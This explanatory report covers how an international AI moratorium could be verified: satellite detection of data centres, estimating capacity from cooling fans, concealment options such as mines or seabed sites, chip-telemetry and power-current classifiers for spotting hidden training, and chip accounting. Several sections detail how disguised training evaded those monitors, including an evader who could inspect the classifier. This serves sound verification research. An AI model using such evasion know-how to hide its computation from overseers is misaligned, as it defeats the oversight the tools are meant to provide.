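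Epoch AI maintains the largest public catalogue of AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, it learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media, databases and its own earlier research, and then turns to satellite images. For example, its staff read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched the county for freshly cleared land, found some likely buildings, and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Three features together distinguish a data centre from a factory or warehouse: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Staff occasionally find other sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while tracing part of a Meta data centre in New Albany, Ohio.

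The catalogue covers 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment, or 19.6 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that these sites had 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. In November 2025, 404 Media reported that the estimate was 15%.

The 46% is not the chance of finding a hidden site. Some of the rest is missing because Epoch AI hasn't looked for it. The catalogue favours large and American sites, and leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024. But nearly every site in it belongs to a company that wasn't trying to hide, and many of these companies advertised. Epoch AI also warns that the catalogue may miss sites below 100 MW, which could add up to a significant amount of computing.

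A systematic search would also be expensive for anyone without their own satellites. The Federation of American Scientists quotes commercial prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, photographing a country the size of China once would cost about $144 million. Analysts need a resolution of about 50 centimetres to identify the equipment, and 30 centimetres or better to count the fans on a cooling unit. It would be cheaper to watch for changes in the free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites and buy sharper images of only the places that change. Sentinel-2's 10-metre pixels are fine enough to show cleared land and new roofs.

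### Estimating a site's capacity from its fans

Once analysts have found a site, they can work out roughly how much computing it could hold. Epoch AI begins with the cooling:

power of computing equipment = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. To estimate a cooling unit's capacity, Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, using features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of the fans. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and their combined capacity is 210.5 MW according to the model. The building's permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

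Epoch AI's model for estimating power from cooling equipment gave answers between 77% and 118% of the reference value where another estimate was available, though Epoch AI had tuned the model on some of the same data. It expects four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, though one such building can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips grow hotter.

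Epoch AI estimates the number of chips in a data centre by dividing the site's power by the power each chip needs, including that chip's share of the power for the server and network. It often has to guess the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time.

An estimate accurate to a factor of 1.4 can distinguish a huge data centre from a medium one, but it is far too coarse to catch an owner who understates the capacity of a declared site. Suppose a company declares 100 MW of computing equipment but has installed 125 MW. The extra 25 MW is well within the estimate's error, yet it could run about 25,000 H100s, enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in under four months.

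### Announcements checked against images

The Federation of American Scientists tested satellite images against other records for two sites. The first was a 100 MW data centre that the company Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced the project on 15 October 2024 and said it had broken ground. An image from the day before shows a perimeter with disturbed earth inside it, confirming that work had begun.

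In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was still only nearing completion in August. Khazna had also promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

Khazna had a commercial reason to exaggerate its progress, whereas a violator would want to understate it or say nothing. The method works in both cases if the analyst knows where to look. Without that knowledge, an analyst would face images like the earliest one of Ajman, taken five months before the announcement. It shows two fenced yards, some vehicles and a few temporary storage units, as at any other building site.

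The verifier's best opportunity is still during construction, because little changes on the outside of a finished building except the number of parked cars. According to the Federation, most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Cleared ground, foundations, steel, roof and cooling units appear in a fairly regular order, and before the roof goes on, the floor layout may show how many rows of machines the building will hold. A verifier who notices the building at the foundation stage has many months to ask questions before the first chip runs.

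The second case was Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built for about 200,000 chips. The local utility had published a map showing an 8 MW substation and a planned 150 MW one. The analyst saw a third substation about the size of the larger one and inferred that it would supply another 150 MW, which matched the utility's plans. Epoch AI's estimate from the cooling equipment was less precise, at 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. The two analyses are not fully independent, because the Federation's author had worked on Epoch AI's images of the site.

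In Memphis, critics also used aerial photographs to catch a company exceeding a limit. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a flight over the site in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra ones. It later received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. Detection worked because the critics knew the address, had a permitted number to compare with, and could pay for a flight in open airspace. They could also count the turbines because these stand outdoors, but a limit on training does not restrict anything that can be counted this way.

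### Innocent sites that resemble data centres

A verifier with access to electricity records could search for large, steady loads instead of buildings, but the search would also turn up many other businesses. Cryptocurrency mines resemble AI data centres most closely, because they are warehouses full of chips that run day and night. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 of these mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, and the largest reach 500 MW. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital and university campuses also draw steady power.

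Ordinary data centres are the largest group. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. This estimate is probably too low because it omits many company-owned and Chinese sites.

Even with the other industries added, this is a manageable list. A state that suspects its rival could check who owns each site and what it makes, then rule most of them out. This would take far more work at 1 MW, where there are somewhere between about 1,325 and 30,000 data centres alone, plus hotels, cold stores and telephone exchanges. At 0.1 MW, the load would go unnoticed among millions of business customers in the United States alone. The verifier would also have to repeat these checks, since an innocent site can change its use. A cryptocurrency mine, for example, already has much of what a secret AI cluster needs, including the substation and a history of high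 power consumption.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, so that combining them narrows the list more than either would alone. This assumption is reasonable for violations that one method misses, since a data centre disguised as a warehouse may still have a suspicious electricity bill. It is much less accurate for false alarms. A cryptocurrency mine has both a steady power load and rows of fans, so both methods will wrongly flag it, as they did the battery factory in the earlier example.

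A site with few backup generators could be either a cryptocurrency mine or an AI data centre. Mine owners have less reason to buy generators because they can tolerate power cuts, but Epoch AI finds that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than a site's peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI data centres.

### What heat and grid records add

Identifying a site as an AI data centre, even with certainty, does not show what its owner is doing with it. The roof hides the chips, and training looks the same as inference from outside. Epoch AI says only that the sites in its catalogue may be used to experiment on, train or deploy models. It often does not know whose models they are, because cloud companies keep many of their rental deals secret. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that site's capacity at 199,000 H100-equivalents but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative".

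How useful satellite images are depends on the agreement. If it requires every owner to declare all large groups of AI chips, as the MIRI draft does, an undeclared data centre is a violation whatever it is computing, so a photograph only needs to lead inspectors to it. Inspectors can also rule out the declared sites when they search for undeclared ones. A company's voluntary promise to stop training comes with no such declarations, and its data centres will be as visible and busy as before because it is still serving customers.

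Thermal images, which record heat instead of sunlight, can at least show whether a site is running. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, by the monitoring company SynMax, describes a thermal drone flight over a 50 MW hall with a reported start date of October 2025. The cooling units on the roof were uniformly cold, so the hall was not yet running. SynMax's *Muskogee's First Data Hall Is Already Live* (2026) describes a 100 MW hall in Oklahoma that a drone flight on 15 July found running about two weeks before its listed start. SynMax's satellite monitoring had shown only gradual change there. SynMax sells this service, chose both cases and gives no error rate for either, but the physics is simple enough to make the results believable.

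Thermal images from satellites are approaching the detail of those from drones. The thermal sensor on the older American satellite Landsat 8 has pixels 100 metres wide, too coarse to pick out a single cooling plant. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres and also works at night. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that every rooftop chiller and substation gives off a heat signal that reveals when a site goes live. According to DataCentreNews UK, SatVu expects a future constellation to pass over a site up to 20 times a day, and also wants to use its images to monitor blast furnaces and cement kilns. So heat will not distinguish a data centre from heavy industry, or training from inference. In a moratorium, thermal imaging may be most useful for checking a promise to switch chips off. If a state agreed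 to leave a data centre idle, a warm roof would be evidence of a breach, and no permitted work could explain it.

Grid records are harder for a foreign rival to get, because meter readings require help from the utility or a spy. In open countries, some of the information is public. The Memphis utility published its substation map, and the American grid operator MISO has reported large new loads, many of them data centres. Intercepting a site's internet traffic reveals little, because the large volumes of data exchanged during a training run stay on cables inside the building.

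### How concealment changes the picture

The sites discussed so far were not concealed. Cankaya argued in *Are you secretly training AI?* that a violator might hide any one physical signature but would struggle to hide all of them at a large site. The essay is theoretical and contains no measurements, so its argument has to be tested against specific kinds of concealment.

Private power generation takes a site off the grid and out of the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is fairly easy at any scale. It is also becoming normal, which makes it less suspicious. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends on-site generation as the most practical way to power the largest new AI clusters in the United States. But gas turbines have exhaust stacks, which critics in Memphis could count from the air, so generating power this way makes a site more visible to satellites.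 Most large sites also join the grid sooner or later, so a big site that never did would eventually stand out. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Epoch AI expects OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas to rely on the grid more over time.

A data centre in an existing industrial building is harder to detect. Teague and colleagues judge that disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial site is the easiest form of concealment, because deliveries and staff movements look unremarkable and there is little new construction to photograph. Verifiers lose their best clue, the long and visible building phase, and must pick the site out from the kind of industrial buildings that cause false alarms. They could still use power records to find a factory that uses more electricity than its output explains, but only if they know both its electricity use and its output.

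A data centre in a mine or an excavated cavern has no roof visible to satellites, but it must still release its heat, and its builders need a cover story for the excavation, such as mining or civil works. Seismic sensors can pick up vibration from its compressors and fans, but someone has to place them nearby, and damping may weaken the signal. Koopmanschap and Barten treat such sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, since the verifier must already have a location in mind.

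The sea is the most exotic hiding place that anyone has studied in detail. Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could run 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, using 150 to 200 MW, and whether anybody would notice. They estimated the warming of the water from the heat released and the volume of water flowing past to absorb it:

temperature rise = heat released / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the site × depth of mixing)

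A calm lake would warm by about 0.7°C, or by 2.4°C in summer when only the top ten metres mix, and a satellite could detect that. The warming off an open coast would usually be smaller than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. Researchers have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for 100 kilometres, but the plant has a capacity of 5,900 MW and releases its water at the surface.

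Listening works only a little better. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, the same frequencies as those at every wind farm and pumping station on the coast. A sensor would also probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres of the site, which usually means inside the suspect's territorial waters.

Building and maintaining the site would be much harder to hide. It would need 75 to 100 steel capsules and a heavy power cable. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle this kind of power cable. Satellites can follow those ships and watch the few shipyards able to make the capsules. Training hardware also breaks down often. One of Meta's Llama 3 training runs, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians fix many such faults by hand, so the operator would need either a lot of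 spare equipment or frequent visits by boat. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state determined to cheat would more likely choose a mine or a factory.

Koopmanschap and Barten likewise think that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. A mid-range site with 30,000 could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in a little over three months at 40% utilisation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to relying on finding secret buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes satellite and infrared images among its methods but says they will probably help most when inspectors can visit the suspicious sites.

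## Experiments on recognising training inside a known data centre

At a declared site, the verifier has to tell lawful inference from forbidden training on identical machines. An inspector inside the building can use readings from the chips, the current in their power cables, and the data passing between them, which are better evidence than overhead photographs. In 2026, researchers tested chip readings and current on real hardware and detected most hidden training, but on no more than eight chips at a time.

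### How training and inference differ

A training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the chip calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error. An optimiser update then changes the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times as much as running the model on it. In a large run, the steps repeat at a regular pace for weeks, and the chip's power draw rises and falls with them.

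Inference has only forward passes. The chip first processes the customer's prompt (prefill), which keeps its arithmetic units busy. It then generates the answer piece by piece (decode) and spends much of that time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory. The load rises and falls with customers' requests rather than in a fixed cycle.

Training a model also takes more memory than running it, because the chip must store the corrections to the parameters and the intermediate results of each forward pass. The constant exchange of updates between chips is another sign of training, but only a verifier with access to the site's internal network can observe it.

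No single measurement at one moment separates training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested 286 inference set-ups on an H100. In 101 of them, the ratio of computation to memory traffic was within the range typical of training. Prefill was among the hardest to tell apart from training, since it uses the chip much as a training step does. A detector therefore has to follow the readings over time.

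### A classifier built on nine chip readings

Nvidia's chips constantly report readings on their own operation. Rahman, of MIRI, and Tajdari, of the University of Virginia, used nine of these readings: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. They took each reading once a second, which does not noticeably slow the chip. The readings contain no part of the model or its data, so an owner could share them without revealing trade secrets.

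The experiments covered 162 different workloads on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200 used in large data centres. Of the 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and scientific simulation. Almost half of the training runs were disguised. The largest model trained had 70 billion parameters.

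The researchers computed 166 statistics from each 30-second stretch of readings, including averages, variability and signs of a repeating rhythm. They fed these to a random forest, a program that combines the votes of several hundred decision trees. It classified 98.2% of the stretches correctly, detecting 98.9% of those with training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the rest. Its likelihood ratio is therefore about 32, somewhat better than the ratio of 19 for the hypothetical alarm used earlier to illustrate Bayes' rule.

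A verifier may meet chips that nobody has tested. To simulate this, Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight chip models and tested it on a ninth, repeating the test with each model left out in turn. With undisguised work, it made no errors on eight of the nine and was more than 99% accurate on the B200. Training on a single chip model worked much less well, and accuracy often fell below 50% when that model was a consumer chip and the test was on a data-centre chip. A verifier would need examples from a range of hardware, but apparently not from every new product.

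Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they invented new disguises for training, measured how many the existing classifier caught, and retrained it. Once the classifier had been retrained on examples of a disguise, it caught every case. The last column below is more important for a moratorium because it gives the results for disguises they left out of the retraining.

| Round | Detected before retraining | Detected after retraining on other disguises |
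|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, evader could inspect the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

On average across the 20 families of disguise, the classifier detected an unfamiliar family 92% of the time. It detected five families less than 90% of the time, and the hardest only 43%. Rahman and Tajdari regard the fifth round as a disaster scenario, in which a developer has stolen the regulator's software. But a state-backed violator might well manage that, so a verifier should keep the classifier secret but not rely on it staying secret.

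The researchers conclude that the defender has the advantage, especially with groups of several chips, where a violator has to disguise the traffic as well as the power use. The energy needed for the backward pass also physically limits how well training can be disguised. On a desktop computer, they measured power at the wall socket as well as on the chip. With several kinds of disguise, the computer used 180 to 230 watts outside the chip, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work, so a simple meter could detect some of the disguised training that the chip readings missed.

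An alarm from this classifier means that the chip is probably training a model, but it does not show how large the run is or whether the rules allow it. The classifier outputs a probability, and the user chooses how high it must be to raise an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to prefer a low threshold, which catches nearly every run, and a cloud company to prefer a high one, which raises fewer false alarms about its customers.

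All these results assume that the readings are genuine. A cloud company can trust its readings because a customer who rents chips controls only the software on them, although the customer may split work between several companies. An owner hiding from a foreign verifier controls everything and could report false numbers. Rahman and Tajdari say that the system would need chips with a protected way of taking the readings, a signature on every message and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that such protections do not yet exist.

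### Checking declared work against a chip's current

A verifier can avoid trusting the chip by clamping its own sensor around the power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this with one Nvidia H200 data-centre chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces of the current, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program separated training from everything else with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The optimiser update was particularly easy to recognise. The most effective disguise of training reduced detection to between 48% and 88%, but a second test for each update raised it to at least 98%.

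Both classifiers learn what training looks like, so a violator may evade them by finding a form of training that looks different. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that instead detects departures from declared work. The owner declares all the work a chip will do, the verifier records the current during that work, and anything that later looks different raises an alarm. The verifier can build this monitor without examples of cheating.

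Kimpson, of the University of Melbourne, also used a single H200, and took about 200,000 measurements a second with a coil around its auxiliary power cable. The 62 runs produced 23.4 hours of recordings over several days. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling. The forbidden work was training, either undisguised or hidden in one of five ways. All the AI work used a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

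The monitor scores each five-second stretch by how much it differs from the recordings of declared work. Kimpson set the threshold to flag 5% of a separate set of declared recordings. Because one unusual stretch is weak evidence, an alarm starts only when three of five successive stretches score above the threshold.

On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds. It also flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches of training under each of the five disguises, though Kimpson measured this on the recordings used for development. None of the disguises was tuned to evade this monitor, and they did not include the one that most reduced detection in the two earlier studies.

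The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. There were no false alarms during the 28 minutes of serving, but a test that short cannot rule out a true rate as high as six an hour. The test day included no prefill, the kind of inference most easily mistaken for training.

Kimpson also tried Gargiulo and Kulp's programs on the new recordings. The version trained on disguised work caught all three runs of one kind of hidden training but also flagged every stretch of prefill. The version trained without disguised work flagged only 2.4% of prefill but missed one of those three runs completely. A verifier could not have told from either program which error to expect. This is the best argument for recording the declared work on the same chips that the verifier will monitor.

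Kimpson's approach is vulnerable because it depends entirely on those recordings, which the verifier makes on hardware that the suspect controls. If the recordings leave out some of the declared work, the verifier may notice at once. When Kimpson built a monitor without recordings of idling, its alarm was on for 99.97% of the time that the chip idled. Other faults give no warning. In one case, idling was missing from the recordings that define normal work but present in those that set the alarm level. This pushed the level so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and gave no false alarms. Similarly, when training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the level, detection of the best-hidden run fell from 100% to zero.

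Kimpson therefore wants the verifier to witness the recordings, spread them over several days and occasionally test the monitor with known training. A monitor built from a single session's recordings flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Tests with known training can also mislead, because after the 5% contamination the monitor still caught more than 99% of undisguised training but missed the hidden run. The test runs have to resemble the cheating that the verifier fears.

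According to Kimpson, an alarm shows only that the chip did something its owner had not declared. While the chip ran non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It also flagged a training run that discarded every update and so produced no model. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in the IAEA's nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent cause.

### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

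Neither experiment measures the size of a hidden run, which a verifier would need to know to enforce a FLOP threshold. Kimpson and colleagues asked how much secret computation could escape a perfect power meter if the verifier knew what work the owner had declared. Every operation uses energy, so the meter does set a limit. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner controls. In simplified form, the limit is

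hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in their energy cost + uncertainty in overhead energy) / lowest energy cost of a hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. With measurements from Nvidia's older A100 chips, the limit on hidden work came to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. It can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format. This is a worst case that real schedules may never reach, but Kimpson and colleagues found one that hid at least 41% of capacity, so a power meter used in this way constrains a violator very little.

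The limit falls sharply, to 5.9%, if the verifier can also rerun the declared work under known conditions and restrict how the owner operates the chips. This is close to the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope audits can achieve. A forbidden run could still fit within that limit at a very large site. If the same share applied to 100,000 H100s, the hidden work could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 20 days.

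### From a few chips to 100,000

Even a small error rate per chip would produce many false alarms in a large data centre. With a false-positive rate of 3.06%, the chip-readings classifier would wrongly flag about 3,000 chips at any moment at a site with 100,000. If every chip there had Kimpson's monitor and produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the site would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

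The verifier does not need to investigate each chip separately, because a large training run uses many chips for a long time. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 chips are training in secret. The classifier would then flag almost 13,000 chips instead of 3,000, a difference too large to be due to chance.

A slower run is harder to detect. The 800 chips that could complete 10^25 FLOP in a year would raise the flagged share from 3.1% to 3.8%. This rise would also stand out clearly if errors on different chips were independent, but they probably are not, because thousands of chips run the same software. One new product with unusually long prompts could produce the same rise. The verifier would have to know how the false alarm rate changes with the mix of work, and nobody has yet measured that in a working data centre.

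Kimpson's test of actual serving lasted 28 minutes on one chip. A longer test could better establish how often lawful work triggers false alarms. To be 95% confident that a site of 100,000 chips would produce no more than ten false alarms a day, a verifier would need about 30,000 chip-days of lawful work without a false alarm. A thousand chips could supply that in a month.

The experiments also covered only a narrow range of work. Kimpson's monitor had to recognise three kinds of declared work from one model. A commercial site runs many models for many customers, and Kimpson did not test how the set of recordings would grow to cover them. Rahman and Tajdari list gaps in their own tests, including serving many users at once and training across several linked machines. They also tested only Nvidia's chips, so their results may not apply to the chips that Google, Amazon and Huawei design.

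Neither study lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training workloads, although reinforcement learning's mix of rollouts and updates may be especially hard to tell from inference. The closest workload Rahman and Tajdari tested was training interspersed with inference. On a single chip, their classifier caught an average of 87% of these workloads when its training data did not include that pattern. Detection may be worse when a developer generates rollouts on one group of chips and updates the model on another, because most of the chips then do no training.

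A sensor on the site's main power line would avoid the need for 100,000 probes. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham developed a detector that tracks the rhythm of a training run in the power draw of a whole data centre. It found training hidden in workloads declared as inference, but the power traces came from a mathematical model of one dominant workload over a background of smaller ones. It remains to be tested whether a real data centre's power draw is as orderly as the model assumes.

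### Recording traffic and rerunning declared work

Researchers have also designed a check that does not depend on what training looks like. The verifier asks the owner to account for everything that enters and leaves the site, and then tests the account. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe how to collect the evidence:

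1. A device on every cable into the site computes a hash of the data that pass through. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the original changes.
2. The verifier receives only the hashes and their times of arrival, while the owner keeps the original data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The owner must send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers check them without showing them to the verifier's staff.
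4. The facility reruns the declared work, for example by giving the recorded prompt to the declared model and comparing the answer with the one that left the site.

An owner who secretly sent out other data cannot produce innocent data with the same hash. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* adds that the evidence can be used to identify each forward pass, so a false record would have to be consistent down to individual answers.

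Two rival states are unlikely to both trust a device that one of them built. Cankaya and colleagues address this with splitters, simple pieces of glass fibre that send a copy of the light to both parties. The owner can confirm that the verifier gets only hashes, and neither has to trust the other's processor. The device also overwrites unused parts of each message and evens out the timing, because a violator could use either to smuggle out information. Even small leaks matter, because a ten-thousandth of the capacity of an ordinary 100-gigabit link could carry a terabyte in about nine days, enough for a model with a trillion one-byte parameters.

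So far this exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and they intend the finished system for sites with 100,000 chips or more. The design assumes that guards or sensors make sure no other cable, radio or disk connects the site with the outside. Even if that holds, the device would make it hard to take a secretly trained model out of the building but would not directly stop anyone from training it there.

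Devices on the cables between chips could help fill that gap. According to *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a device at one level of the network records traffic at that level and above but can miss traffic below. A device between racks, for instance, does not record traffic between chips in the same rack. A modern rack may hold 72 chips, each faster than an H100, and 80 H100s can complete a 10^24 FLOP run in a year, so a run of that size could fit inside one rack. Such a device would therefore work well for a ban on runs above 10^26 FLOP, which need thousands of chips working together, but poorly for the strictest proposals.

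Rerunning the work may not reproduce the original results exactly, because chips may add numbers in a slightly different order and get slightly different answers. The checker must tolerate these differences. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* judges that developers could probably exploit this kind of tolerance to get around the checks in existing prototypes. It expects stricter checks to delay developers by at least a year if governments introduce the checks early enough.

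### What Amodo and Lucid have built

The engineering company Amodo Design has run some of the first hardware tests for such a system, and it provided the chip and sensors for Kimpson's study. The company's *Memory Wipes* reports on a way to erase everything a data centre has stored, so that the owner cannot carry over an undeclared, half-trained model from one check to the next. The verifier has the owner fill all the memory with numbers that take a long time to compute, then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations. An owner who kept some memory for other data would have to recompute the missing numbers and would answer too late.

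The engineers first tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory. They then measured how fast an H200 and its host processor could generate the numbers. From this they estimate that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes if the tray has no disks. With disks it could take more than a day, because a test drive slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed once its fast cache was full. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for wipes every few minutes, so even a 43-minute wipe is about ten times too slow. Amodo is looking into erasing disks in parallel and keeping storage outside the trays.

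Lucid Computing is further along commercially. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), it has 15 employees, raised $13 million in November 2026, and sells cryptographic proof of where an AI model ran. The proof comes from the hardware, so a customer need not rely on the cloud company's word. Under a moratorium, this could help a verifier confirm that declared chips are still at their declared site, but proof of location does not reveal whether the chips are training.

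### Whether to verify inference only

People who work on these tools disagree about what to build first. Some want to focus on inference-only verification, which would show that monitored chips are used only to run permitted models. The alternative is to verify training too, by checking that each run stays within agreed limits. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) observes a growing preference for the inference-only approach and cites the AI 2040 project's plan to start with inference and add verified training later.

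Inference is easier to check than training. An answer depends only on the prompt, the fixed parameters and some recorded settings, so the verifier can pick one at random and rerun it alone. A training step depends on all the steps before it, so checking one requires a saved copy of the model from just before that step. Under a complete ban on training, the verifier also does not have to count FLOP or judge which training methods are allowed. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that FLOP totals would probably not be enough for verification, because they reveal too little about what a developer is doing.

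There is also an economic reason to develop verification tools quickly. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, points out that the tools are not ready, so a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Checking that data centres run only inference might be the quickest way to switch them back on, which would greatly reduce the economic cost of accepting a moratorium.

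Lui objects only to devoting most technical and political effort to these checks, and does not dispute that they are useful. Lui concedes that verified training is arguably more demanding, but it would let some training continue. This matters because all four proposals with numerical thresholds allow smaller runs. If verifiers can check only inference, states that want to keep those runs must exempt some chips from the checks or trust each other about what those chips do. Reinforcement learning is also a problem, because a developer could produce rollouts with a permitted model and use them for training elsewhere, and rerunning the answers would find nothing wrong with them.

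Beginning with inference is reasonable for a short moratorium that halts all training at large sites. For a longer one, the parties could confine lawful small-scale training to separate groups of chips and limit the number in each group. Eighty H100s cannot do much more than 10^24 FLOP in a year at ordinary utilisation, and inspectors can count chips without new technology. The limit would have to fall as chips got faster, and inspectors would still need to check that no group passed a partly trained model to another.

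## Chip purchases and the record of smuggling and sanctions cases

Inspectors learn little from counting the chips at declared sites unless they also know how many exist elsewhere. If chipmakers have sold 20 million and inspectors have found 19 million, one million still need to be accounted for. AI chips suit this kind of bookkeeping because so few companies can make them. US export controls already provide evidence of how well it works when buyers lie. The United States has tried since 2022 to keep its best chips out of China, but smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of them there.

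### Few makers, many buyers

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the world's advanced logic chips, which do the arithmetic. It also dominates the packaging that joins these chips to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. They also think nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex.

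A verifier can check a chipmaker's declared output against its suppliers' sales, since each chip takes a known amount of wafer, packaging and memory. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a cross-check of this kind. For the wafers, the sum is roughly

chips made = wafers used × chips per wafer × yield

where the yield is the share of chips that work. A company that left chips out of its books would seem to have bought too much memory. But outsiders have to estimate the yield, and if it is really 5% higher than they assume, 20 million chips on paper are 21 million in reality.

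Records of chip purchases may name the wrong customers even when the total is correct. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese firms use shell companies to get past the customer checks of foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs.

### What the untraced chips could be

Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's tally, 4.5 million have no named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of these to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to both smaller known companies and unknown ones.

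Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 for all its research, training and customers. The untraced chips could provide two and a half times as much computing. Part of the gap exists only because Epoch AI has not finished assigning chips to customers. For China, its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives one national total and leaves the breakdown by customer for later.

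Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales among owners partly by using Nvidia's statements about how much of its revenue comes from the largest cloud companies. Nobody followed individual chips to a building. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also counts who owns the chips, not who uses them, so OpenAI may be using chips that Microsoft owns, and a violator could rent chips from a listed owner.

The count is too rough to reveal a small hidden stock of chips. Most of the intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error in its Oracle figures that had added about a million H100-equivalents to the "other" owners. If Koopmanschap and Barten used figures from before that correction, the untraced remainder is nearer 3.5 million. A year-long run of 10^26 FLOP needs 8,000 H100s, which is one in every 2,500 of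 the chips counted and about 1/125 of the Oracle error.

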